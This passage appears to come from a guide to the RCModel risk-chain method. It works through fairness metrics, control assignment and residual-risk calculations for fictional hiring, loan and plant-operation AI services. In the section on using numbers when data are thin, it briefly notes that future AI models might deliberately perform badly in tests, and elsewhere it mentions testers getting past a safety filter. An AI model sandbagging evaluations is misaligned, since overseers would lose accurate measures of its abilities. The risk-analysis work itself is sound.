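| Passed by the AI | 100 | 30 |
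| Qualified among those passed | 70 | 21 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| Pass rate | 20% | 6% |
| Qualified but rejected | 30 | 79 |
| Recall | 70% | 21% |

The model has rejected 79 qualified women and 30 qualified men, although the service meets its target for both sexes. A manager who compared precision by sex would miss this gap, because precision is the same for both and leaves out everyone who failed the screening.

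The test for releasing a new model might not catch the problem either. Across both groups, the AI correctly assesses 852 out of 1,000 people, or 85%, well above the 70% that Company A requires. This figure assumes that the test data correctly labels who is qualified. If past recruiters also rejected qualified women, the model's predictions would match their mistakes and its score could be even higher.

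Company A fails the standard usually called equality of opportunity, the name used in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), a paper on building fairer AI for recruitment. The standard requires similar recall across groups, so that qualified people have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. At Company A, a qualified man has a 70% chance of passing, while a qualified woman has a 21% chance.

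Company A can't calculate these two figures because it never learns which rejected applicants were qualified. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a general problem: the decision-maker sees the true outcome only for people it has accepted, so a fairness measure that uses only those outcomes misses any disparity among the people it has rejected. Pass rates don't depend on how anyone would have performed, so Company A could find the gap between 20% and 6% from its own records if it knows the applicants' sex.

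But the pass rates don't prove that the model is unfair, because the company's records would look the same if fewer women were qualified. Suppose only 30 of the 500 women were qualified and the AI still passed 30 women, 21 of them qualified. Precision would still be 70% and the women's pass rate 6%, but recall would be 21 out of 30, or 70%, the same as for men.

To tell the two cases apart, the company could interview a random sample of the 470 women it had rejected. A sample of 100 should contain about 17 qualified candidates if 79 of the 470 are qualified, but only about two if nine are. A hundred extra interviews is a lot for a company that would otherwise hold 130, but it could run the check once a year or use a smaller sample. The company could also have a second model predict the missing outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes. This is cheaper, but a model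 trained only on accepted applicants may be wrong about rejected ones.

The risk factor is that Company A judges the service by precision alone. Correcting this wouldn't change any verdict, but it would help people notice the bias, so the factor belongs to discovery. It fits best under auditability, a service provider element that appears in neither version of the fairness chain. Matsumoto and Ema come close to covering it under traceability, where they propose comparing results by attribute during training and saving the comparison. That might reveal a gap in the training data, but it wouldn't show what happens to later applicants.

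### Measuring the gap in real hiring

In the United States, regulators compare pass rates by a standard called the four-fifths rule. The impact ratio is a group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 may point to discrimination if the difference is also statistically significant. In the Company A example the ratio is 6% ÷ 20%, or 0.3. To test for significance, the analyst divides the difference between the rates by its standard error:

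z = (0.06 − 0.20) ÷ √(0.13 × 0.87 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ −6.6

The 0.13 is the pass rate for both groups combined. The usual threshold is 1.96 in either direction, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to about 4.2 million real applications from pymetrics, a company whose models screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position turned the results into "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers usually rejected people whom the model didn't recommend.

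Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. This gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The other racial groups also passed, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had found no problem either. But applicants compete for particular jobs, and US guidelines apply the rule to each job. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position, they found that 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to the positions that disadvantaged them.

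Pooling pass rates across jobs can hide a bias because a low rate in one job may cancel out a high one in another. Bommasani and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet could still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall. Company A runs the same risk because it serves many group companies and types of job. Pass rates by sex could look fair across the whole group while one subsidiary rejected nearly every woman who applied for an engineering post. The comparison therefore has to be made at the level where the harm occurs.

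The study is also relevant to prevention. The pymetrics games didn't explicitly contain demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from every model. Some disparities remained, so such measures don't replace the comparison.

The 10.62% figure is cautious. It is corrected for the fact that, with so many positions, some will fail the test by chance. Without that correction, the share is 17.6%. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 who did, so they expect their results to understate the problem. For Company A, the missing race data would itself be a discovery factor, because a company that doesn't ask applicants about race can't compare their pass rates by race.

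However, Bommasani and colleagues measured who passed without trying to establish who deserved to. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, came closer to answering this by inventing applicants. From real job advertisements, they wrote résumés with exactly the required qualifications, then made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. Because they knew which candidate in each pair was better, they could count how often a language model failed to choose that candidate.

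Castleman and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. Most did well when three qualifications separated the candidates, but two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, chose the better candidate in only 73% to 88% of pairs. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which AI had written the résumés, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% or 50%. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, most errors were refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate. When the candidates had unequal qualifications, the models wrongly favoured people of different races and sexes at similar rates.

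Company A could use such pairs to test its model without interviewing anyone it had rejected. The results would probably be too favourable, since real applications are messier. When Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from an online forum, the rate of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The test would also miss qualities that don't appear on paper.

None of these measures shows which rejections the company should reconsider. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that audits comparing groups have this limitation. They can show an employer that a gap exists, but not which rejections caused it or why, and they don't help a rejected candidate who wants to appeal. The paper proposes examining decisions one at a time to detect and explain bias, but not to remedy it automatically. Company A would still have to decide whom to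 invite back. If it couldn't identify the affected women, it could have people reread all 470 rejected applications.

### Common sorting errors

One common mistake is to sort by layer, so that technical weaknesses go under prevention and human ones under response. The filled cells of the table then run diagonally from the AI system's prevention to the user's response, nearly as they do in the published example. This may be because Matsumoto and Ema drew their chain in the order in which information passes from the system to the provider and then to the user. The analyst can check for this mistake by asking the three questions again in each layer.

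Another mistake is to sort the name of an element instead of a particular weakness. The entries are then single words, such as "traceability", or the same sentence appears in two columns, as with "consensus". Completing the sentence "The outcome arises, goes unnoticed or stays uncorrected because..." usually forces the analyst to be specific. It also exposes entries that merely restate the harm, such as "Nobody selects fairly because fair selection does not take place".

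Analysts may also count a measure as prevention when it only reveals the problem. A weekly report of pass rates by sex, for example, does not change any verdicts itself. It may lead to a better model, but only after someone notices the gap and acts on it. If a prevention column consists mostly of logs, reports and reviews, the service may have very little that stops the harm.

The usual error at the response stage is to treat a better model as a complete correction. The analyst can check an entry by considering someone already harmed, such as a woman whom Company A wrongly rejected in March. Retraining the model in July may help the next applicant, but the response column is incomplete if nothing in it would lead anyone to reopen her application.

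The analyst may also change the outcome halfway through the table, starting with wrong predictions and then switching to wrong rejections. The recruiter's final decision then seems to fit under both prevention and response. If the team keeps arguing over where to put the recruiter, it should go back to the wording of the scenario. Choosing wrongful rejection as the outcome would move most of the recruiter's failures to prevention. In the published example, this would leave the response stage almost empty, because nothing in the example helps applicants the company has already rejected.

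## Drawing the chain and choosing controls

Once the analyst has sorted the risk factors, the next job is to mark their elements on the map and join them with a line. For R001 of the 2020 list, the fairness scenario, Matsumoto and Ema draw the line in this order:

- AI system: data balance → generalization → interpretability → traceability
- Service provider: fairness → transparency → consensus
- User: human autonomy → expectation → controllability → proper use

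The line traces the steps that lead to one unfair rejection. The model learns to favour men, nobody can see or check why a woman failed, the AI department doesn't warn recruiters, and a recruiter who trusts the model's verdict sends the rejection.

### Rules for drawing the line

The line follows the order in which the factors become apparent, but it may branch, turn back or start in any layer. Matsumoto and Ema expect the people involved to keep discussing and improving the chain after the first drawing.

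Their own example is a single line that starts in the AI system and never turns back. A fuller chain for Company A would be messier:

- Two lines would merge at the model. One would start from the small number of foreign applicants in the training data, and the other from recruiters' unfair decisions, which supply the labels.
- The line would branch once someone had discovered the bias. One branch would hold whatever keeps the company from suspending the model, and the other whatever keeps it from reopening old applications.
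- The line would loop from the recruiter's final decision back to the training data, because each day's decisions become new labels.

Later cases use more of this freedom. In the University of Tokyo's *Case01 Recruitment AI* (2022), the chain for inaccurate feedback starts with the recruiters who give it, then passes through the data and the model to the provider. The same university's *Case07 Loan Examination AI* (2022) describes an imaginary Bank A, whose AI estimates how much an applicant can borrow and at what interest rate. Its fairness chain starts with the provider. The loan department decides what fairness requires before the developers review the data.

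Company A's 2020 chain doesn't reach fairness until the fifth element. Bank A's order seems better, because developers can't review data for unfairness until they know what would count as unfair. Bank A's eighth step also spans two layers, with the provider and the loan officers reaching a shared understanding of how accurate the model is and which applicants it tends to judge negatively.

### When information and stages run in different orders

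In Matsumoto and Ema's line, the stages happen to follow the order in which information passes from the system to the provider and the user.

The two orders can easily differ. Information at Company A reaches the recruiter last, so a recruiter's unfair decision would come last in that order. But the decision also becomes a training label, which makes it a prevention factor, so it comes first in stage order. Deleting rejected applications is a fault in the system's records, which come early in the flow of information, but it causes harm at the response stage, the last of the three.

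When the two orders differ, the analyst should follow the stages and use the flow of information only to arrange factors within a stage. The line is meant to show where people could still stop or correct the harm, and ordering it by the flow of information can hide those points. An analyst who put the recruiters' decisions only at the end would probably suggest reminding recruiters to be fair, and might never look at the labels.

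Later chains introduce a third order, the order of work. They number controls instead of joining weaknesses, and *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* describes drawing a chain as reviewing tasks and their sequence. The numbering isn't consistent. Company A and Bank A both need an agreement that staff will work by hand if the AI fails. This agreement is the sixth control in Company A's chain for unstable performance, after the switch to another way of working, but the first in Bank A's chain for breakdowns. Bank A's numbering makes sense as a list of jobs, since people have to make the agreement before anything breaks. But the agreement takes effect only at the response stage, so it helps to label each control with its stage as well as its number.

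### The controls for the fairness scenario

Matsumoto and Ema suggest thirteen controls for eleven elements. The table gives the stage of each.

| Stage | Element | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Data balance | Adjust the proportions of groups, such as men and women, in the training data |
| Prevention | Generalization | Remove features such as sex and nationality from the model's inputs |
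| Discovery | Interpretability | Have the model output the basis of its judgement, such as the importance of each feature |
| Discovery | Traceability | Save a comparison of results by group during training; save the grounds for each verdict during use |
| Discovery | Fairness | List the characteristics that need care and tell everyone involved |
| Discovery | Transparency | Tell recruiters if the model tends to judge particular groups negatively |
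| Discovery | Consensus | Agree with recruiters on the model's accuracy, the points that need care and who is responsible for the final decision |
| Response | Human autonomy | Keep these points in mind and avoid relying too much on the AI |
| Response | Effectiveness | Check the model's accuracy and the points that need care |
| Response | Controllability | Make clear who has the final say; set out whether the AI's verdict was adopted |
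| Response | Proper use | Check for discrimination before making the final decision |

The analyst can treat "effectiveness" here as a slip for "expectation", the term used in the drawn chain. The Japanese original by 松本 and 江間 has the same mismatch, so the translator didn't cause it. In the 2021 guide, the University of Tokyo defines expectation as understanding how accurate the service should be, and gives knowledge of the service's negative tendencies as an example. Effectiveness means understanding how the service affects its users. The suggested control fits expectation much better, and the university's later fairness chain has a similar control under "expectation".

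The English translation of the second controllability control is misleading. It seems to require a personnel department representative to accept the AI's judgement as final, which would remove the human check that the rest of the column is meant to protect. 松本 and 江間 ask only that someone state whether the AI's verdict was adopted, to inform the final decision.

Two of the controls can also conflict. Removing sex from the model's inputs is sensible, but the company needs to know each applicant's sex to compare results by sex. If the developers deleted this information everywhere, they would weaken discovery for the sake of prevention, so Company A would have to keep it in a separate record that the model never uses.

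The control for human autonomy is little more than advice to be careful. A more specific version would have recruiters record their own opinion of an application before seeing the AI's verdict. The company could then check whether they had done so and how often the verdict changed their minds.

### A different scenario with the same number

In the 2021 guide, R001 is about judging performance for each type of job, but at Bank A it is about losing customers through overly strict screening. Anyone who uses both documents should therefore give the year along with the number.

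Each of the nine controls in the guide's chain for R001 has at least one owner, meaning the department or person who has to carry it out.

| No. | Element | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accountability | Set a suitable performance target for each type of job | Personnel departments of Company A and the group companies |
| 2 | Scalability | Organise staff to develop the models | Company A's personnel department |
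| 3 | Capability | Provide computing environments for several models | IT department |
| 4 | Data balance | Gather enough training data for each type of job | AI development department |
| 5 | Accuracy | Develop a sufficiently accurate model for each type of job | AI development department |
| 6 | Proper use | Feed pass and fail results back to the models | Recruiters |
| 7 | Traceability | Store usage logs | IT department |
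| 8 | Auditability | Validate each model's performance | Personnel departments of Company A and the group companies |
| 9 | Sustainability | Retrain the model | Company A's personnel department |

This line starts with the provider, moves to the AI system, reaches the user at the sixth control and then turns back. It demonstrates the drawing rules better than the 2020 example. It also starts in a sensible place, because nobody can judge whether a model for engineers is good enough until someone has decided how good it should be.

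The choice of the personnel department as owner of the ninth control is less convincing. That department presumably can't retrain a model itself, and two of the university's other chains for Company A have it "request" retraining. The university's chart of everyone's tasks doesn't show who carries out the request. It lists the IT department as providing the environment for retraining, but it doesn't list retraining as a task for the AI development department, which would seem the natural choice.

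### Choosing among the controls

Matsumoto and Ema recommend weighing the size of the risk, technical difficulty, cost-effectiveness and continuity, but give no weights or scores. They add that two providers with the same chain may choose different controls, because they differ in their responsibilities and in how much of the service they run. For example, a firm that bought its hiring model from a supplier might be unable to change the training data, so it would have to rely more on checking the results.

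The table applies these criteria to four possible controls at Company A.

| Control | Effect | Cost and difficulty | Who can do it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct unfair labels in past applications | Changes the verdicts themselves | High, since people must reread old applications | Personnel and AI departments | Only while recruiters' new decisions are fair |
| Remove sex and nationality from the inputs | Limited if other details stand in for them | Low | AI department | Until developers add new inputs |
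| Compare pass rates by sex every month | Changes no verdict, but can reveal a gap | Low if the company records sex | Personnel department | As long as someone has the job |
| Name the people who may overrule the model | None until someone suspects a mistake | Low | Head of personnel | May fade as recruiters get used to the model |

Correcting the labels looks like the strongest control, but the improvement would slowly disappear if recruiters were still unfair, because Company A retrains its model daily on their latest decisions. The monthly comparison is much cheaper and would show whether this was happening. A company that could afford only one expensive control might therefore do well to add a cheap one like this.

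The provider can rule out some controls before weighing the rest. Matsumoto and Ema mention models that are too complex and users whom the provider can't train to judge well enough. In the second case, giving users the final say won't achieve much, so the provider needs a control elsewhere in the chain.

### What happens when a stage is empty

Matsumoto and Ema advise that not every factor needs a control. This is reasonable for single factors because several of the suggested controls overlap. For example, transparency and consensus both involve telling recruiters about the model's tendencies. The advice becomes risky when all the factors a company skips belong to the same stage.

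If Company A chose no discovery controls, it would never learn whether its prevention had worked, and most of its response controls would go unused. Only responses that apply to every case could still be used. For example, recruiters could read every rejected application in full without first suspecting a failure, but this would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

If the chain had no response controls, the monthly comparison might show that few women were passing, but the rejections would continue while people argued about who could stop the model.

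An empty prevention stage is easier to accept if people can undo the harm in time. A recruiter can correct a wrong prediction before the applicant hears about it, but a wrong setting in an oil plant could do damage before anyone reacts. So a company can skip many individual factors, but it should keep at least one working control each for discovery and response, and leave prevention empty only where the harm is reversible.

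The number of controls in a chain is a poor guide to whether a stage is missing. Bank A's chain for slow processing has only five: adequate computing power, an alert, a performance record, an investigation of the cause and an improvement to the system. They cover all three stages, even though none is the user's responsibility. Company A's chain for overreliance on the AI has seven controls, but none would reveal that recruiters had begun to follow the model blindly. Counting how often each recruiter disagrees with the model would be a simple addition. Bank A's chain for the same problem includes storing the AI's results, but nobody is assigned to examine them.

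### Assigning the roles

After choosing controls for each scenario, the analyst collects them in a summary and then draws up a role chart listing every party's tasks. In the Japanese edition of the loan case, the University of Tokyo's *Case07 ローン審査AI*, this step also includes getting the parties to agree. Agreement matters most when the parties are separate firms, as in the University of Tokyo's *Case11 Guidance in Plant Operation* (2022).

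In this fictional case, operators at an oil firm, Company A (unrelated to the hiring company), must adjust the plant by hand whenever they change its raw materials. The work is difficult and few veterans are left. Company B interviewed veterans to build a system for scoring how well the plant is run, then trained an AI by trial and error in a simulated plant. The service displays recommended settings in the control room when the AI scores at least as well as a veteran. Company C, a contractor, helps develop the model.

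In scenario R008, the AI produces abnormal settings and nobody can restore normal ones. The university names an owner for each of its nine controls, then lists everyone's tasks again in the role chart. The table compares the named owners with the tasks in the role chart.

| No. | Control | Owner beside the chain | Owner in the role chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on suitable settings and rules for correcting abnormal ones | A and B | A and B |
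| 2 | Train the model to be accurate | B and C | C, if "develop new model" covers it |
| 3 | Correct abnormal settings automatically | B | C |
| 4 | Record each correction | B | B, if "usage logs" covers it |
| 5 | Show operators that a correction has taken place | B | Nobody |
| 6 | Make sure operators know they have the final say | A | A |
| 7 | Judge the settings properly | A | A |
| 8 | Test the model and decide whether to retrain it | B | B |
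| 9 | Change the model | B | B |

The role chart lists no owner for the fifth control, and the next two controls depend on it. Suppose the AI recommends a dangerous temperature and the system replaces it with a safe one. Unless the screen shows the correction, the operators see only the safe temperature and don't know the model failed, so although they have the final say, nothing prompts them to intervene.

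Company B owns the third control in one place and Company C owns it in the other, so each firm might assume that the other had set and tested the limits. The firms could avoid this by splitting the control into smaller tasks, with Company C writing the correction software, Company B testing it, and Company A's operators approving the limits.

The summary also calls for access controls against attacks on the system and for someone to handle faults, but the chart assigns neither job to anyone. The university drew no chain for the scenarios about attacks or fault investigation, so those controls never reached the step where it assigns owners.

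To find such gaps, the analyst can check whether each control appears in both the summary and the role chart. In the loan case, the fifth control in Bank A's fairness chain, checking whether the model is fair, is missing from the summary and therefore from the chart. Another control automatically sends applicants with unstable predictions to a person for a final decision. It appears in the summary, under the obscure name "negative object processing", but not in the chart. The Japanese edition has both omissions too.

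The analyst should also ask whether each owner can do the job. Bank A's chart makes loan applicants responsible for the "automatic control for illegal input", which would block people who enter false information or link someone else's social media account. Dishonest applicants are unlikely to block their own applications. The university probably made this mistake because the control belongs to "limitation", an element in the user layer, and it chose the owner based on the layer. But the layer only shows where the control acts. Bank A's IT services department already has the task of detecting illegal input, so it should probably do the blocking as well.

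## Estimating how much risk a chain leaves

Matsumoto and Ema don't use the RCModel to estimate how often a stage fails or how much harm remains once the controls are in place. But they want service providers to make clear how much risk they will tolerate, which is hard to do without a rough idea of how much risk there is. The following calculation adds to their method, using the same three stages.

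### A formula for the harm that remains

When a service makes many similar decisions, an analyst can count the wrong ones that nobody puts right:

Residual harm = N × u × (1 − d × r)

- N = the number of decisions
- u = the share that go wrong despite the prevention controls
- d = the chance that someone discovers a wrong decision
- r = the chance that someone corrects a wrong decision after discovering it

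Suppose Company A's model gives 1,000 verdicts and 4% of them, or 40, are wrong. Recruiters notice half of the wrong verdicts (d = 0.5), or 20, and correct 60% of those (r = 0.6), or 12. The other 28 wrong verdicts stand, including 20 that nobody noticed and 8 that somebody noticed but left alone. An engineer would recognise this as a small event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail.

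The table shows what Company A would gain from different improvements.

| Improvement | u | d | r | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 28 |
| Halve the errors | 2% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 14 |
| Better discovery | 4% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 18.4 |
| Better response | 4% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22 |
| Better discovery and response | 4% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.6 |

Halving the errors is the best single improvement, but improving both discovery and response removes more wrong verdicts. Better discovery alone removes 9.6 and better response alone removes 6, while the two together remove 20.4. The combined gain is larger than the sum because recruiters also correct more of the errors they would previously have missed.

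Because d and r are multiplied, neither discovery nor response removes any wrong verdicts without the other. If nobody may overrule the model, r is zero, and all 40 wrong verdicts stand even if recruiters notice every one. If r stays at 0.6, perfect discovery still leaves 16. When the company can raise either chance by the same amount, it should raise the lower one. Here, raising d by ten percentage points would remove 2.4 more wrong verdicts, compared with 2 for the same increase in r.

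### When one stage affects another

The table changes one number and keeps the others fixed, which may be unrealistic. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong verdicts are obvious and recruiters notice 90% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and recruiters notice only 10%. The average is still 50%, and 28 errors still remain. The developers then stop the model making obvious mistakes. This halves u to 2%, but d falls to 0.1 because only subtle errors are left. The result is 18.8 wrong verdicts, not 14, because recruiters would have corrected more than half of the errors that the developers removed.

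The formula also ignores mistakes that the checks cause. In the example, the model gets 960 verdicts right. If recruiters wrongly overturn 2% of those, they create about 19 new errors while correcting 12 old ones, and the applicants would be better off without the check. An analyst should therefore count wrong corrections as well as missed errors.

A third problem is that the result is an average. An average works well for unrelated mistakes that recruiters notice one at a time, but a bias against women is a pattern, and people tend to discover the whole pattern or none of it. If there is a 50% chance that someone sees the pattern and the company can then correct 60% of the wrong verdicts, it ends up with either 40 wrong verdicts or 16, never the average of 28.

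### The cost of delay

The formula leaves out time, but a bias does more harm the longer it continues. Suppose that from 1 January, a bias makes Company A wrongly reject 40 of the 1,000 applications it receives each month. At the end of each month, someone compares the pass rates of men and women. If each comparison has a 50% chance of exposing the bias, discovery takes an average of two months and 80 wrong rejections. If the chance is 90%, the averages fall to about 1.1 months and 44 wrong rejections. Each month that managers then spend arguing about who may suspend the model adds 40 more.

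Delay can also make the other numbers worse. Once the company has filled its vacancies, it can do little for the people it rejected. If this lowers r from 0.6 to 0.2, then 36 of every 40 wrong verdicts stand instead of 28. Uncorrected errors also become training labels, so u may rise.

A misleading indicator can cause more delay than no indicator. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) cite the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which conflicting readings from two pressure gauges confused the operators. They argue that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a false explanation. Company A's highlighted keywords could mislead a recruiter, who may take an innocent-looking keyword as proof that the verdict was fair.

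The monthly calculation assumes that if the comparison misses the bias in January, it has a fresh chance of catching it in February. This is reasonable if January had too little data to show a clear gap. But if the company compares precision instead of pass rates, it may miss the bias every month for the same reason, and repeating the check won't help.

### Common cause: when safeguards fail together

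Suppose a service has three safeguards and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 1,000. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a shared fault disables all three. The chance that they all fail becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 21 in 1,000

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, sets out the same calculation for two barriers. It warns that even a small common cause can dominate the result when the separate failures are rare. It also warns that having several barriers doesn't make them independent.

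Testing each safeguard separately would hardly reveal the problem. Each would fail in 11.8% of cases instead of 10%, and an analyst who multiplied the three test results would expect all three to fail together in fewer than 2 cases per 1,000. To find the real rate, the company has to check whether the other safeguards also failed in cases where one did.

A common cause also changes which improvements are worth buying.

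| Change to the three safeguards | Joint failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Make each one ten times less likely to fail by itself | 20 |
| Add a fourth of the same kind | 20 |
| Halve the frequency of the shared fault | 11 |
| Replace one with a safeguard that fails three times in ten but escapes the shared fault | 9 |

The best option in the table is a safeguard that is three times as likely to fail as the one it replaces. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about research into making advanced AI safe. They calculate that ten techniques which each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. Research should therefore often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one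 that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They also check seven techniques for seven possible weaknesses and tentatively find that the techniques share many of them. This comparison is theoretical, so it can suggest where failures might coincide but not how often they would.

Company A's past hiring decisions are a clear common cause of failure. If recruiters unfairly rejected women, the same prejudice affects the training labels, the test that should catch a biased model and perhaps the recruiter's final decision. A risk chain would show these as separate controls at the prevention, discovery and response stages, even though the same prejudice can defeat all three.

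A second recruiter from the same team wouldn't help much. The company needs a check that uses a different source of information, such as interviews with rejected applicants or tests with invented résumés. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends the same approach for machinery, where two protection systems might measure different physical quantities or use different power sources.

Using one AI to check another may also introduce a common cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by different people from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents, which used 23 models and three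 programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure. Changing the model is therefore not enough to make a check independent. If Company A used a second language model to review the first one's verdicts, it would still have to test whether the two made the same mistakes.

An analyst can look for common causes by listing what each control in the chain depends on, such as a dataset, a supplier, a person or a budget. Anything that appears at two stages deserves attention. Budgets are easy to forget, but one round of cuts could end the monthly comparison and leave recruiters without time to reread applications.

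### How researchers estimate these quantities for AI

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long made such calculations on a much larger scale, under the name of probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and combine the results. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the approach to general-purpose AI, with an emphasis on harm to society. For a scenario in which someone misuses an AI, a simplified version of their calculation is:

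P(harm) = P(the AI has the capability) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given the misuse)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it, just as r in the residual-harm formula applies only to discovered errors. This keeps the analyst from multiplying probabilities measured under unrelated conditions.

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose one of nine likelihood bands instead of estimating an exact probability. The highest band covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level between 0 and 9. Team members estimate separately and then discuss any large differences. If they still disagree, they keep the highest well-justified estimate.

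The assessors may use test results as evidence, but they have to judge how far the results apply. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, the assessors would consider how closely the test resembled real misuse, then record the result as partial support for an estimate. Company A would face the same question if it estimated d by planting known errors in recruiters' work, since planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones.

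Wide bands make sense for rare disasters but are less useful for choosing controls at Company A. A band from 1% to 10% would contain both 28 and 14 wrong verdicts per 1,000, so halving the errors would not change the band. Keeping the highest estimate makes it harder to overlook a serious danger, but it also means the results shouldn't be used as averages.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, aim for finer estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They have developed their method mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these quantities without AI, then ask experts how much an AI with a given test score would change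 them. Experts give a most likely value and a range, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from the ranges to produce a spread of possible losses, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

To apply the technique to Company A, suppose managers think that u is between 2% and 6%, d between 0.2 and 0.8, and r between 0.4 and 0.8. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three quantities are unrelated, the average is still 28 wrong verdicts per 1,000, but about nine simulations in ten fall between 14 and 45. The most favourable combination gives 7 and the least favourable gives 55. A careless company may well have many errors, poor discovery and poor response together, which would make the extreme results more likely than in the simulation.

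*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of handling such connections. One is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead into it. For Company A, the event "past recruiters were unfair" could lead to biased labels, a misleading test and an uncritical final decision. Another is a copula, a function that describes how closely quantities vary together without stating what causes what. The review comes from the same organisation as Murray and colleagues' method. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses a Bayesian network to combine the estimates for cyberattacks.

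### Whether to use numbers when data are thin

Murray and colleagues say their models are hard to validate because there is little evidence on actual harm from AI, and they don't claim that the method works for gradual effects such as job losses. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their risk levels depend on judgement and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. They also warn that assessors may stick too closely to the examples they are given, and say that failures shared by several AI systems still need better modelling.

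Touzet and colleagues add that nobody can foresee every path to harm from a general-purpose AI, and that future models might deliberately perform badly in tests. They caution that people tend to trust a number more than it deserves, especially when it looks precise. They give the example of a model that wrongly treats attempts at online fraud as independent. Real attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so the model would underestimate the chance that they eventually succeed.

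Numbers can still help because people can check and argue about them. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is easier to prove wrong than a prediction that it will rise "significantly". At Company A, one manager might put d at 0.9 and another at 0.3. When they compare reasons, they may find that one was thinking of single mistakes and the other of a bias across thousands of applications. Numbers also let a company set a limit. If Company A tolerated no more than 10 uncorrected errors per 1,000 verdicts, only the last option in the first table would meet the limit.

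Rough ranges can also show which quantity the company most needs to measure. With the other two quantities at their midpoints, varying u across its range changes the result by 28 wrong verdicts, compared with about 14 for d and 8 for r. Company A should therefore start by measuring its error rate, although this is difficult because it knows so little about the people it rejects. Some conclusions don't depend on the error rate. For example, when r is 0.6, raising d from 0.5 to 0.9 removes about a third of the remaining harm whether the model makes 40 errors or 400.

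The strongest objection is that the total includes only the scenarios somebody thought of, so any harm missing from the list counts as zero. The estimates may also go out of date quickly, because Company A's model may change tomorrow, whereas a nuclear engineer can often use years of failure records for a pump. These limits make the formula better suited to comparing controls on a known scenario than to proving that a service is safe.

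SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, goes further. According to Touzet and colleagues, engineers have to provide evidence from observations, measurements or tests that a submarine meets fixed requirements, and the programme doesn't certify submarines on the basis of probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can verify them. Company A could treat parts of its response stage in the same way. It could ask the person responsible to switch the model off during a drill and measure how long recruiters take to start screening by hand, instead of guessing the chance that someone would suspend a biased model.

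## Applying the three stages to incidents that have happened

Matsumoto and Ema hoped that people would use the RCModel for "prior and subsequent risk assessment", but the published cases are all prior assessments. Most describe fictional services, and past incidents only supply ideas for scenarios. Analysing a past incident is easier in one respect, because the analyst already knows which scenario occurred. It can also show how long each stage lasted, which an analyst can only guess in advance.

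### A procedure for looking back

The analyst keeps the three stages but adds dates:

1. Fix the outcome in one sentence, choosing something that people could still have corrected. "A car kills a pedestrian" leaves nothing to put right, so every factor would fall under prevention. "A car is on course to hit a pedestrian" leaves at least a few seconds for discovery and response.
2. Build a dated timeline. Give the source of each entry, and keep what people knew at the time apart from what they learned later.
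3. Mark when the outcome arose, when someone who could act on it noticed, and when they corrected it. If a time is uncertain, write down the earliest and latest it could have been. Correction may need two times, one for stopping the harm and one for repairing it.
4. Work out the two delays, then sort the factors by their effect on them.
5. List the controls that worked as well as those that failed.

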